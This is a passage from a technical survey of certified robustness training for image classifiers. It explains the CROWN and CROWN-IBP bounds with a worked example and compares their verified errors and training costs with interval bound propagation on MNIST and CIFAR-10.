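The upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line, and any other valid straight line would be higher somewhere in the range. The lower line goes through the origin with slope α. It doesn't rise above the graph for positive z because αz is at most z, or for negative z because αz is negative while the ReLU is zero.

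No single lower line is best for every purpose, because a steeper line fits better for positive inputs and worse for negative ones. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) therefore treats every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 as a tightest lower line.

CROWN picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. To the right of zero this area is a triangle of size (1 − α)u²/2, and to the left it is a triangle of size αl²/2. Their sum is linear in α, so the minimum is at one end of the allowed range:

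- α = 1 if u is at least |l|, so that most of the range is positive
- α = 0 if u is smaller than |l|

Fast-Lin, an older method equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound, gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). The result is the parallelogram that DeepZ uses, with area |l|·u. CROWN's region has area |l|·u/2 plus half the square of the smaller of |l| and u, so it is never larger than the parallelogram. For neuron z₂ in the example network, whose range is [−0.2, 0.6], the parallelogram has area 0.12 and CROWN's region has area 0.08.

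Zhang, Weng and colleagues tested the rule on fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Compared with Fast-Lin, it raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The improvement is not guaranteed for every input, because a smaller area between a neuron's bounding lines can still lead to a looser bound on the output. *Fastened CROWN* reports such cases.

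### The forward and backward passes

CROWN-IBP first runs the interval rule through the network, exactly as IBP does. This gives the limits l and u for every hidden neuron and, with elision, an interval bound on every margin.

A second pass then computes another bound on each margin. It runs from the last layer to the first, but it is separate from the backward pass that computes gradients. For the margin over class j it works as follows:

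1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. The coefficients are the differences $w_y - w_j$ between the two classes' weights, as in elision.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its two lines. If the neuron's coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line. Stable ReLUs need no approximation, since each one either passes its input on or returns zero.
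3. The expression is now linear in the inputs of those ReLUs. Substitute the affine layer $Wh + b$ that produces these inputs, and collect the terms for each neuron of the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels are left.

The choice of line in step 2 keeps the result a valid lower bound, because a positive coefficient times an underestimate gives an underestimate, and so does a negative coefficient times an overestimate. The pass has to run backwards because the sign of a neuron's coefficient depends on all the later layers. The sign also depends on the class, so the pass may use a neuron's lower line for one margin and its upper line for another.

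For a network with $L$ affine layers, the coefficients on the pixels are

$$a_j = (w_y - w_j)\, D_j^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D_j^{(1)} W^{(1)},$$

where each $D_j^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the chosen lines. If $b_j$ collects all the constants, then $m_j \ge a_j \cdot x + b_j$ for every allowed input $x$. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box, because each pixel goes to whichever end of its range lowers the result. Around an image $x_0$ this gives

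$$\underline{m}_j^{\text{lin}} = a_j \cdot x_0 + b_j - \varepsilon \sum_k |a_{j,k}|.$$

Unlike in the interval rule, effects of opposite sign can cancel in step 3, because absolute values appear only once, at the pixels.

Full CROWN also uses the same backward pass to bound the hidden neurons, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' bounds from the interval pass instead. Both methods give the same bounds in the first hidden layer, because interval bounds are exact after one affine layer. In deeper layers the interval bounds are usually wider than CROWN's, which makes more neurons unstable and moves the lines that bound the ReLU further from it.

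### The linear bound on the example network

In the example network the margin is h₁ − h₂. The interval pass puts z₁ in [0.4, 1.2] and z₂ in [−0.2, 0.6]. The first neuron is stable, so h₁ = z₁. The second has the coefficient −1 and therefore needs its upper line, with slope 0.6/0.8 = 0.75:

h₂ ≤ 0.75·(z₂ + 0.2) = 0.75·z₂ + 0.15

The margin is then at least z₁ − 0.75·z₂ − 0.15. Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

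margin ≥ 0.25·x₁ + 1.75·x₂ − 0.15

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at the lower ends of the ranges, x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1, and equals 0.075 + 0.175 − 0.15 = 0.10. This positive bound proves the input robust, which the interval bound with elision, −0.2, did not.

The true minimum is 0.2. The remaining gap of 0.1 comes entirely from the upper line. At x = (0.3, 0.1), h₂ is 0.2, but the line is at 0.3. The DeepZ zonotope also gave a lower bound of 0.1 on this network, because the upper edge of its parallelogram is the same line.

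Anyone implementing the method from the paper should use the upper line from the main text, because Zhang and colleagues omit a minus sign from the line's constant in the appendix that lists the exact terms. With the appendix's constant, the calculation here would give an invalid lower bound of 0.40, twice the true minimum.

### What the shortcut saves

Suppose a network has L layers of n neurons each and n_out classes. Ordinary classification multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix in every layer, which takes on the order of L·n² multiplications per image.

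A backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each quantity it bounds. For the margins that is about n_out rows, so the pass takes on the order of L·n²·n_out multiplications. To bound a hidden layer in the same way takes n rows, and each step back then multiplies two n × n matrices, at n³ multiplications. The hidden layer at depth m needs m such steps. Over all the hidden layers this adds up to the order of L²·n³, and with the pass for the margins the total for full CROWN is

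$$O\big(L n^2 (L n + n_{\text{out}})\big) \quad\text{against}\quad O\big(L n^2\, n_{\text{out}}\big)$$

for CROWN-IBP. The interval pass adds only about two ordinary forward passes, too little to change the second formula.

For a network with five layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, the formulas give about 25 billion multiplications for full CROWN and 50 million for CROWN-IBP, roughly 500 times fewer. Full CROWN also stores far larger matrices because it needs a row of coefficients for every neuron in each hidden layer. CROWN-IBP saves another factor of about two because training needs only lower bounds on the margins, while ordinary CROWN also computes upper bounds.

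The gain is even larger for convolutional networks. A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, which graphics processors can do efficiently. Full CROWN, however, has to multiply the matrices of two neighbouring convolutional layers with a diagonal matrix of slopes between them. The slopes differ from neuron to neuron, so the product is no longer a convolution with shared weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, no efficient operation exists for this multiplication, and existing programs either write out at least one of the convolutions as a full matrix or use sparse matrices, both of which are inefficient on graphics processors.

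CROWN-IBP avoids forming such a product by starting from the small matrix of margin coefficients and multiplying it by one layer at a time. Each row has the shape of a layer's output, so a transposed convolution, which is a standard operation, can carry it back through a convolutional layer without writing out that layer's matrix.

The formula still depends on the number of classes. Each image needs one row for every class except the true one, which has no margin over itself, so 10 classes need nine rows and 1,000 classes need 999. *Examples*, part of the documentation for auto_LiRPA, a later software library for such bounds, describes a technique called loss fusion as essential for 200 or 1,000 classes and gives its speed-up as about 50 times.

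With ten classes, the measured slowdown was smaller than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. One of their wider MNIST networks took 17 minutes with IBP, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP and about 45 hours with Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method, all on a single GPU. They explain the small difference between IBP and CROWN-IBP partly by better use of the hardware. The other reason is that they compute the linear bound only while ε is rising, which was half of the 3,200 epochs for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

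### When the interval bound is the tighter one

If the linear bound were always better, there would be no reason to go back to intervals once the network had settled. But Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with IBP and computed its verified error with three different bounds:

| Data set and radius | Interval | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
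| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.4, interval bounds verified more than 80% of the test images as robust, while CROWN verified almost none. These results are for full CROWN, which also uses linear bounds for the hidden neurons, so loose interval bounds on those neurons did not cause CROWN's poor result.

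This would happen in the example network if the margin were h₂. The true minimum of h₂ is 0, and the interval rule gives 0 because a ReLU never returns a negative number. CROWN uses the lower line here, and its rule sets α = 1 because most of z₂'s range is positive. The bound is then the minimum of z₂, which is −0.2. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 would give −0.15, and only a slope of 0 gives the correct answer.

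Always choosing a slope of 0 for the lower line would make CROWN-IBP's linear bound at least as tight as the interval bound. Between l and u, the lower line would then never fall below 0 and the upper line would never rise above u, which are the limits the interval rule gives the neuron. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also observed that CROWN is often very loose on IBP-trained networks, but they proved that it is always tighter than IBP with a suitable choice of lines. The failures in the table therefore come from the slope rule, which minimises the area around each neuron separately, and not from linear relaxation itself.

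Zhang and colleagues had a different reason for not training on a linear bound to the end. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method, raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked the size of the weights in its second layer. The weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink, while the verified error rose steeply. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing and the verified error did not rise much. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on a linear bound leads the optimiser to tighten the bound simply by making the weights small, which leaves the network too little capacity to classify well. One small network is weak evidence for this, but the poor accuracy of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' networks at large radii is consistent with it.

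Zhang and colleagues are less sure why intervals do better. Interval propagation is itself a ReLU network of the same depth that takes x − ε and x + ε as inputs and outputs the margin bounds. Training on the interval bound is the same as training this second network for ordinary accuracy, which gradient descent does well. The corresponding network for a linear bound is more complicated and has on-off switches with no useful gradient. In the first version of their paper, they credited IBP's success to the "power of non-linearity". In the published version, they call this an open question and conjecture that the interval network's simplicity explains it.

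### Mixing the two bounds in the loss

The loss for one image combines the interval bound $\underline{m}^{\text{int}}$ and the linear bound $\underline{m}^{\text{lin}}$ with a weight β (beta):

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(-\big[(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}^{\text{int}} + \beta\,\underline{m}^{\text{lin}}\big],\, y\big)$$

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, $z$ is the vector of ordinary logits, and κ weights the ordinary loss as in IBP. At β = 0 the loss equals IBP's. At β = 1 the intervals are used only to bound the hidden neurons.

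The mixture is a valid lower bound on the true margin for any β between 0 and 1. If the margin is at least $p$ and at least $q$, then it is at least $(1-\beta)p + \beta q$, because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of its two terms. The cross-entropy computed on the mixture is therefore still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network at β = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.05.

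A mixture of the two bounds is never tighter than the better one. In the example, the linear bound alone proves the input robust, but the mixture does not. Taking the larger bound for each margin would also be valid, and tighter, but training would then depend on whichever bound was better for each image. With β, the experimenter decides which bound influences the weights at each stage of training.

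As in IBP, the total is guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss only when κ = 0. Zhang and colleagues left κ out of the first version for this reason, and argued that mixing two valid bounds stabilises training better than IBP's mixture of two losses. The published version restores κ as a way to trade verified accuracy against accuracy on unaltered images. In the first version, β is the weight of the interval bound and rises from 0 to 1. In the published version, it is the weight of the linear bound and falls from 1 to 0, although the appendix still describes it as increasing.

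### The schedule for β

In most published experiments, β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the same steps in which ε rises to its training value. The network trains on the ordinary loss alone before these steps, and CROWN-IBP is identical to IBP after them.

The following table shows the schedule on the example input, with fixed weights and κ falling from 1 to 1/2. The linear bound is 0.6 − 2ε up to ε = 0.1, where both neurons are stable, and 0.7 − 3ε after that.

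| Stage of the ramp | ε | β | Interval bound | Linear bound | Mixture | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Halfway | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| End | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.62 |

The loss rises a little more slowly than with IBP but ends at the same value. In a network this small, the interval and linear bounds stay close together. In a deep network, the interval bound can be orders of magnitude lower, so even a small weight on it matters. If the interval bound were −100 and the linear bound 0, a mixture with β = 0.9 would still be −10. CROWN-IBP therefore also depends on increasing ε slowly.

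Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between the two bounds during the ramp for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. The linear bound was much tighter at first, but the difference shrank to nearly zero by the end, so switching to the interval bound changed the loss very little. They argue that the tighter bound keeps the loss in a reasonable range while training searches for weights that suit the interval rule.

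The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where β stayed at 1 throughout, so the linear pass runs until training finishes. There was a good reason to keep the linear bound, since Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' linear method had beaten IBP at that radius. The verified error also comes from the linear bound.

The two versions of the paper show how much this choice mattered. In the first, Zhang and colleagues switched to the interval bound at 2/255 too, and the median verified error over eight mid-sized networks trained without the ordinary loss was 53.90%. In the revised version, they fixed β at 1 and report 50.83% for the same eight architectures, while the figures for IBP are unchanged. Part of that gain may come from verifying with a different bound. But the median network's standard error, which does not depend on the verifier, also fell from 40.07% to 34.20%.

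Zhang and colleagues say that they did not tune β. They set its final value to 1 where earlier work had found that linear methods performed better, and to 0 elsewhere. On a new data set, where nobody has made that comparison, a user would probably have to train with both values.

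## CROWN-IBP: what the experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP in two ways. They trained the three networks from the IBP paper at full length to see how low the verified error could go, and many smaller networks on shorter schedules to see how reliably each method worked. CROWN-IBP had lower verified error than IBP in nearly every comparison, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than nine.

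### The main comparison

To get a fair baseline, Zhang and colleagues retrained IBP in the code base Gowal and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-10, they trained both IBP and CROWN-IBP for 3,200 epochs on 32 TPU cores, increasing ε during 1,600 of them. They tried three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss: fixed at 0, falling from 1 to 1/2 as in the IBP paper, and falling from 1 to 0.

The table gives results for the large network, using whichever κ schedule gave the lowest verified error. The verifier is the interval bound, except for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, where it is the linear bound.

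| Data set and radius | IBP as published, verified | IBP retrained, verified | IBP retrained, standard | CROWN-IBP, verified | CROWN-IBP, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.75% | 1.08% | 2.24% | 1.17% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.75% | 2.12% | 4.13% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.47% | 2.12% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.80% | 2.74% | 12.06% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 55.19% | 39.22% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
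| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.52% | 70.81% | 58.43% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | none | 78.12% | 68.97% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

The published figure at 8/255 is the corrected one, without the extra PGD loss. In 21 comparisons between CROWN-IBP and IBP networks with the same κ schedule, CROWN-IBP had the lower verified error every time and the lower standard error in 19. In the other two, both on MNIST at 0.1, IBP's standard error was lower by three or four images out of 10,000.

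The best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 misclassified 54.02% of the unaltered images, and these mistakes make up about four fifths of its verified error. PGD raised the error to 65.42%, which is 1.52 points below the verified error. A better verifier could therefore lower the verified error by at most 1.52 points, and any larger improvement would require a more accurate network.

The results at 16/255 were the first certified results on CIFAR-10 at that radius. Zhang and colleagues point out that their best network at 16/255 has lower standard error (66.06% against 71.33%) and lower verified error (76.80% against 78.22%) than the best network of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues at 8/255. Their network still classifies only about a third of the unaltered images correctly.

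### How the baseline changes the gain

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP's verified error is 66.94%. This is 1.50 points below the 68.44% that the IBP paper reports for the interval bound, and 6.58 points below the corrected figure of 73.52%. The 6.58-point difference overstates the linear bound's contribution, because a slightly different training schedule had already reduced IBP's error to 72.68%, and letting κ fall to 0 reduced it further to 70.81%. CROWN-IBP's error is 3.87 points below that last figure, or 4.28 points below IBP's when both methods keep κ at 0, as the 66.94% network did.

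In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues trained only smaller networks. Their best verified error at 8/255 was 70.79%, worse than the 67.96% that Gowal and colleagues had published. Zhang and colleagues noted that others could reproduce a verified error of only 71% to 72%, and cited a discussion on the IBP code's issue page.

At 2/255 the choice of baseline matters even more. CROWN-IBP's verified error of 46.03% is 9.85 points lower than the published IBP network's when that network is evaluated with the interval bound, but only 3.95 points lower when it is evaluated with the MIP solver. It is practically equal to the 46.11% of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, though CROWN-IBP has a lower standard error, 28.48% against 31.72%.

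On MNIST at 0.3, CROWN-IBP's error is 1.19 points lower than the published IBP result. The gain looks larger in the introduction of the CROWN-IBP paper, which gives IBP's error as 8.55% instead of the 8.21% in its results table. At 0.4, part of the gain comes from a longer training schedule that Zhang and colleagues used only for CROWN-IBP. With IBP's original schedule, CROWN-IBP's error was 12.84% instead of 12.06%. Zhang and colleagues report that the longer schedule raised IBP's error by one or two points, so they used the better schedule for each method.

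### More robust, or only easier to verify?

A lower verified error can mean that the network resists more attacks or only that the verifier can prove more about it. PGD errors can sometimes distinguish the two. At 2/255, PGD fooled the three retrained IBP networks on 49.72% to 50.54% of the images, more than the best CROWN-IBP network's verified error of 46.03%, so even a perfect verifier could not bring the verified error of those IBP networks down to 46.03%.

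In 11 of the 21 pairs, CROWN-IBP's verified error is below the PGD error of the IBP network with the same κ schedule, so the CROWN-IBP network has the lower true robust error. These 11 include all three MNIST pairs at ε = 0.2 and all three CIFAR-10 pairs at ε = 2/255, although in one of the CIFAR-10 pairs the gap is a single image.

None of the pairs on MNIST at 0.4 is settled this way. When κ falls from 1 to 0, the true worst-case error is between 11.14% and 14.80% for IBP and between 9.47% and 12.06% for CROWN-IBP. These ranges overlap, so the 2.74-point difference in verified error could come mostly from a tighter interval bound.

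### Network size and radius

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that CROWN-IBP helps most when the network and the radius are large. The next table gives the reduction in verified error, in percentage points, with κ fixed at 0 for both methods.

| Data set and radius | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
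| MNIST, 0.4 | 8.19 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 9.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.36 | 2.98 | 4.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

On MNIST, CROWN-IBP's gain over IBP grows with the radius but not with network size. On CIFAR-10, the gain grows with network size and shrinks as the radius grows. The large gain at 2/255 also reflects a difference in method, since CROWN-IBP used the linear bound until the end of training at that radius.

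The retrained networks also help show whether IBP benefits from a larger network on CIFAR-10, which the missing PGD loss had left unclear. At 8/255, with κ falling to 1/2, moving from the small network to the large one barely changed IBP's verified error but reduced CROWN-IBP's by about four points. IBP's error was 73.04% for the small network, 73.58% for the medium one and 72.68% for the large one, while CROWN-IBP's was 73.51%, 71.55% and 69.55%.

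The small network at 8/255 is also an exception to the claim that CROWN-IBP outperforms IBP for every architecture and every κ schedule. IBP's verified error there was 0.47 points lower with κ falling to 1/2 and 0.22 points lower with κ falling to 0.

### The trade-off controlled by κ

A larger final κ gives the ordinary loss more influence and usually lowers the standard error at the expense of the verified error. These are the results for the large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

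| Method | κ | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | fixed at 0 | 59.41% | 68.96% | 71.22% |
| IBP | 1 to 0 | 58.43% | 68.73% | 70.81% |
| IBP | 1 to 1/2 | 49.01% | 68.14% | 72.68% |
| CROWN-IBP | fixed at 0 | 54.02% | 65.42% | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 0 | 55.27% | 65.71% | 67.76% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 1/2 | 45.47% | 65.74% | 69.55% |

For CROWN-IBP, ending κ at 1/2 instead of keeping it at 0 lowers the standard error by 8.55 points and raises the verified error by 2.61. The PGD error barely changes. Most of the rise in verified error therefore comes from the interval bound proving robustness for fewer inputs, unless PGD misses more attacks on the network trained with the larger κ.

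CROWN-IBP's network with a final κ of 1/2 has lower standard and verified errors than all three IBP networks, so its advantage doesn't come just from trading one error for the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training with final κ values of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, each with eleven starting values. The final value mattered far more than the starting value. At a verified error of 70%, they estimate that CROWN-IBP reduces the standard error from roughly 55% to 45%.

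The CROWN-IBP paper recommends lowering κ from 1 to 0 during training as a safe default, and warns that training without the ordinary loss (κ fixed at 0) can noticeably harm standard accuracy. In the large CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 and 8/255, however, fixing κ at 0 gave slightly lower standard and verified errors than the recommended schedule. This is weak evidence against the advice, because the results come from single runs and differ by about a percentage point or less.

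On MNIST, the trade-off between standard and verified error partly disappeared. At perturbation radii of 0.2 and 0.3, CROWN-IBP with a final κ of 1/2 had the lowest standard error and the lowest verified error. Those networks were trained at a radius of 0.4. At 0.4, a final κ of 0 again gave the lowest verified error.

### The stability study

To test whether the method was reliable across networks, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for a single GPU, and compared the best, median and worst verified errors. They used the same radius for training and testing. They also varied the number of epochs over which ε rises, from 10 to 60 on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10.

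The following results are for the longest ramps, with κ fixed at 0. Each cell gives the best, median and worst verified error.

| Data set, radius and group | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, 10 small networks | 10.54 / 12.02 / 20.47% | 8.87 / 11.29 / 16.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3, 8 medium networks | 10.43 / 10.83 / 11.99% | 7.46 / 8.47 / 8.57% |
| MNIST, 0.4, 10 small networks | 16.72 / 18.89 / 37.42% | 15.38 / 18.57 / 24.56% |
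| MNIST, 0.4, 8 medium networks | 15.17 / 16.54 / 18.98% | 12.96 / 13.43 / 14.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 9 small networks | 72.07 / 73.34 / 73.88% | 71.28 / 72.15 / 73.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 8 medium networks | 72.75 / 73.23 / 73.82% | 70.79 / 71.61 / 72.29% |

For the medium MNIST networks, even the worst CROWN-IBP result is better than the best IBP result. For the small networks at ε = 0.4, the medians are almost equal, but IBP's worst result is nearly 13 points worse than CROWN-IBP's. This is consistent with the claim that CROWN-IBP prevents bad runs.

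On CIFAR-10, by contrast, CROWN-IBP had lower errors than IBP with long ramps, but the gap between its best and worst networks was slightly larger.

One IBP run on CIFAR-10 did go badly wrong. With κ falling to 1/2, the worst medium network at 8/255 had a verified error of 97.93%, against 76.66% for CROWN-IBP's worst. The network had still learned to classify, with a standard error of 54.12%, about the same as that of the other networks, but its interval bounds had stayed too loose to prove robustness for more than a few images. It had not collapsed to giving every image the same label, which would have produced a verified error of 90%.

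With κ fixed at 0 and a short ramp, IBP failed to converge properly on some architectures. Adding the ordinary loss made its training more stable, but CROWN-IBP still had lower verified errors across the different ramp lengths.

The spread between architectures is an imperfect measure of stability, because some of these networks do worse for lack of capacity. Repeated runs of the same network test stability more directly. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP to train each of ten small MNIST networks five times at each of four radii. The standard deviation of the verified error was 0.3 points or less in 37 of the 40 cases, and the largest was 0.9. They did not report the same test for IBP, so these results show that CROWN-IBP is repeatable on MNIST but not that it is more repeatable than IBP.

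The first version of the paper also covers Fashion-MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, where DiffAI's Box training had once failed on a fully connected network. Zhang and colleagues trained 18 convolutional networks in this setting, and none failed that way. The best CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 21.27%, compared with 22.07% for the best IBP network.

### Do tight early bounds explain the gain?

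Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the tighter linear bound early in training. They point to the gap between the linear and interval bounds, which shrank to almost nothing as ε rose. Their explanation does require the linear bound to be tighter at the start, but the measurement doesn't show that the gap affects the final error. The interval bound would probably also tighten during ordinary IBP training, which works by tightening it.

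The design of CROWN-IBP provides better evidence. Except at 2/255, CROWN-IBP trains on exactly the same loss as IBP once ε reaches its full value. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the two methods also shared a training schedule, so the 4.28-point difference with κ fixed at 0 must come from training during the ramp. IBP's failures under short ramps also fit this explanation, since a short ramp gives the network less time to adapt to loose bounds.

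The explanation is less convincing if lack of time is the only problem, because IBP had a ramp of 1,600 epochs on CIFAR-10 and still finished about four points behind. Perhaps a loose bound early in training leads to weights that are hard to move away from later. The linear bound also has different gradients from the interval bound, and these experiments do not separate the effect of the gradients from that of tightness.

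### Why linear bounds fail on networks trained with IBP

Wong and Kolter's convex polytope and CROWN often prove robustness for fewer images than intervals do on networks trained with IBP, because their linear lower bounds for ReLUs can fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues also saw this on Fashion-MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, intervals left 23.49% of the images unproven, compared with 36.85% for CROWN and 44.64% for the convex polytope.

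Lyu and colleagues prove that the interval rule is a special case of CROWN. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the interval rule bounds the output with two flat lines, at 0 and u.

*Fastened CROWN* contains a theorem that replacing every line with one at least as tight over the whole range never loosens CROWN's final bound. A lower line with slope 1 is tighter than the flat lower line for positive inputs but looser for negative ones, so the theorem does not apply, and CROWN can give a looser bound than the interval rule.

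On ordinary networks this seldom matters, because ignoring the dependence between neurons loosens interval bounds far more. IBP training removes much of that looseness. Its loss does not penalize how far below zero a neuron's range extends, since the interval rule cuts off the negative part, but CROWN's lower line with slope 1 does depend on it. IBP training therefore probably reduces the errors that hurt interval bounds but not those that hurt CROWN. Full CROWN also uses its own bounds for the hidden neurons, so an error in one layer can make more neurons unstable in the next. This fits the MNIST results, where the difference between CROWN and intervals grows from 1.22 points at a radius of 0.1 to 54.58 at 0.3.

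### Does training on linear bounds over-regularise?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear training shrinks the weights too much at large radii, an effect they call over-regularisation. In the first version of the paper, they presented this as a finding. They argued that training on a linear bound implicitly penalises the sum of the absolute weights in each row of a weight matrix.

Such a penalty comes from the formula for the linear bound, which subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients on the pixels. Smaller weights reduce the subtraction, and the effect grows with ε. However, the interval rule also multiplies by absolute weights, and does so at every layer instead of once. For a single affine layer, the two bounds are identical. The formula alone therefore can't explain why linear training should shrink weights more than interval training does.

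The experimental evidence is a plot from one small MNIST network, whose second-layer weights shrank under the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues but not under CROWN-IBP. The plot shows the ℓ∞ induced norm of these weights, which is the largest sum of absolute weights leading to any one output and limits how much the layer can widen an interval. The final verified error was about 50% with Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method and about 11% with CROWN-IBP.

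The plot shows that small weights and poor results occurred together in this network, but not that the small weights caused the poor results. Both changes followed the rise in ε, and a third factor could have produced them. The norm of one layer is also an uncertain measure of capacity, because shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's can leave a ReLU network's output unchanged. The two methods also differ in more than the type of bound, since the linear method here used random projections to estimate its bounds.

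A fairer test would keep CROWN-IBP's linear bound until the end of training at a large radius and compare the result with the usual switch to intervals. Zhang and colleagues always switched to intervals at the larger radii, so they did not make this comparison. They kept the linear bound at 2/255, and the network had a much lower standard error than the IBP network, so any harm from linear training must depend on the radius.

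Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons in networks trained with IBP or CROWN-IBP become dead, meaning their input range lies entirely below zero, so they always output zero. They think this could also restrict what the network can represent.

Results at small radii give the conjecture some indirect support. On MNIST, linear methods did better than IBP and CROWN-IBP at these radii when the training and test radii were equal. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP was overfitting. One network trained at a radius of 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. When they added a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the training error rose to 0.98% but the test error fell to 3.60%, slightly below the 3.67% of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. At a radius of 0.2, the same penalty reduced the test error from 6.06% to 5.48%.

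An explicit penalty on the weights gave CROWN-IBP roughly the advantage that linear training had at small radii, as one would expect if linear training already contains such a penalty. Stopping training early worked about as well, with a best verified error of 3.55% at a radius of 0.1, so the benefit is not specific to small weights. Overfitting probably also explains why Gowal and colleagues got better results on MNIST by training at a larger radius than they tested.

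### Training time and memory

Appendix J of the CROWN-IBP paper gives training times on a GPU with 11 GB of memory. The last column shows the linear method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, with 50 random projections to speed it up.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two small convolutional layers | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
| MNIST, four convolutional layers | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 9.9 hours |
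| CIFAR-10, two small convolutional layers | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 40 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 23 minutes | 69 minutes | 14.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, large network on four GPUs | 11.2 hours | 25.4 hours | not timed |

The linear method's speed disadvantage grows quickly with network size. On the timed networks, it was at most about 156 times slower than IBP, so the "factor of hundreds" in the paper's abstract is somewhat higher than the paper's own measurements with random projections.

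The linear method also needed a lot of memory. On the small network in the weight-norm plot, it used four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP and took eight times as long. For some larger networks, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the linear method's batch size to fit it in memory. Full CROWN needs a lot of memory even without training. Lyu and colleagues needed more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

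CROWN-IBP worked about as well on four ordinary GPUs as on 32 TPU cores. On the GPUs, the large CIFAR-10 network reached a verified error of 45.50% at 2/255 and 67.11% at 8/255, within about half a percentage point of the TPU results.

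## First extensions: deeper networks, text and larger image sets

Most of the results described so far come from plain convolutional networks with at most seven layers, trained to sort small images into ten classes. In 2019 and 2020, researchers tried interval-based training on much deeper networks, on text, and on image sets with hundreds of classes. Each setting required additions to the original methods.

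### Deeper networks and abstract layers

Interval bounds widen from layer to layer, which makes deep networks difficult to handle. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, warned that in networks as deep as ResNet-18 the bounds can grow exponentially and overflow before the analysis reaches the loss. They extended DiffAI with abstract layers, which change only the analysis, and with a small language for describing training losses.

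An abstract layer changes the shape that the abstract interpreter passes on but does not affect the network's ordinary computation. These layers work on the hybrid zonotope, which has a box radius for each neuron and columns of shared errors.

- A correlation layer selects some neurons and turns the box radius of each into a new column. The shape stays the same, but later layers can now cancel these errors against one another.
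- A decorrelation layer removes columns and adds their absolute values to the box radii. This makes the analysis faster but less precise. One version keeps only the few columns with the largest total effect.

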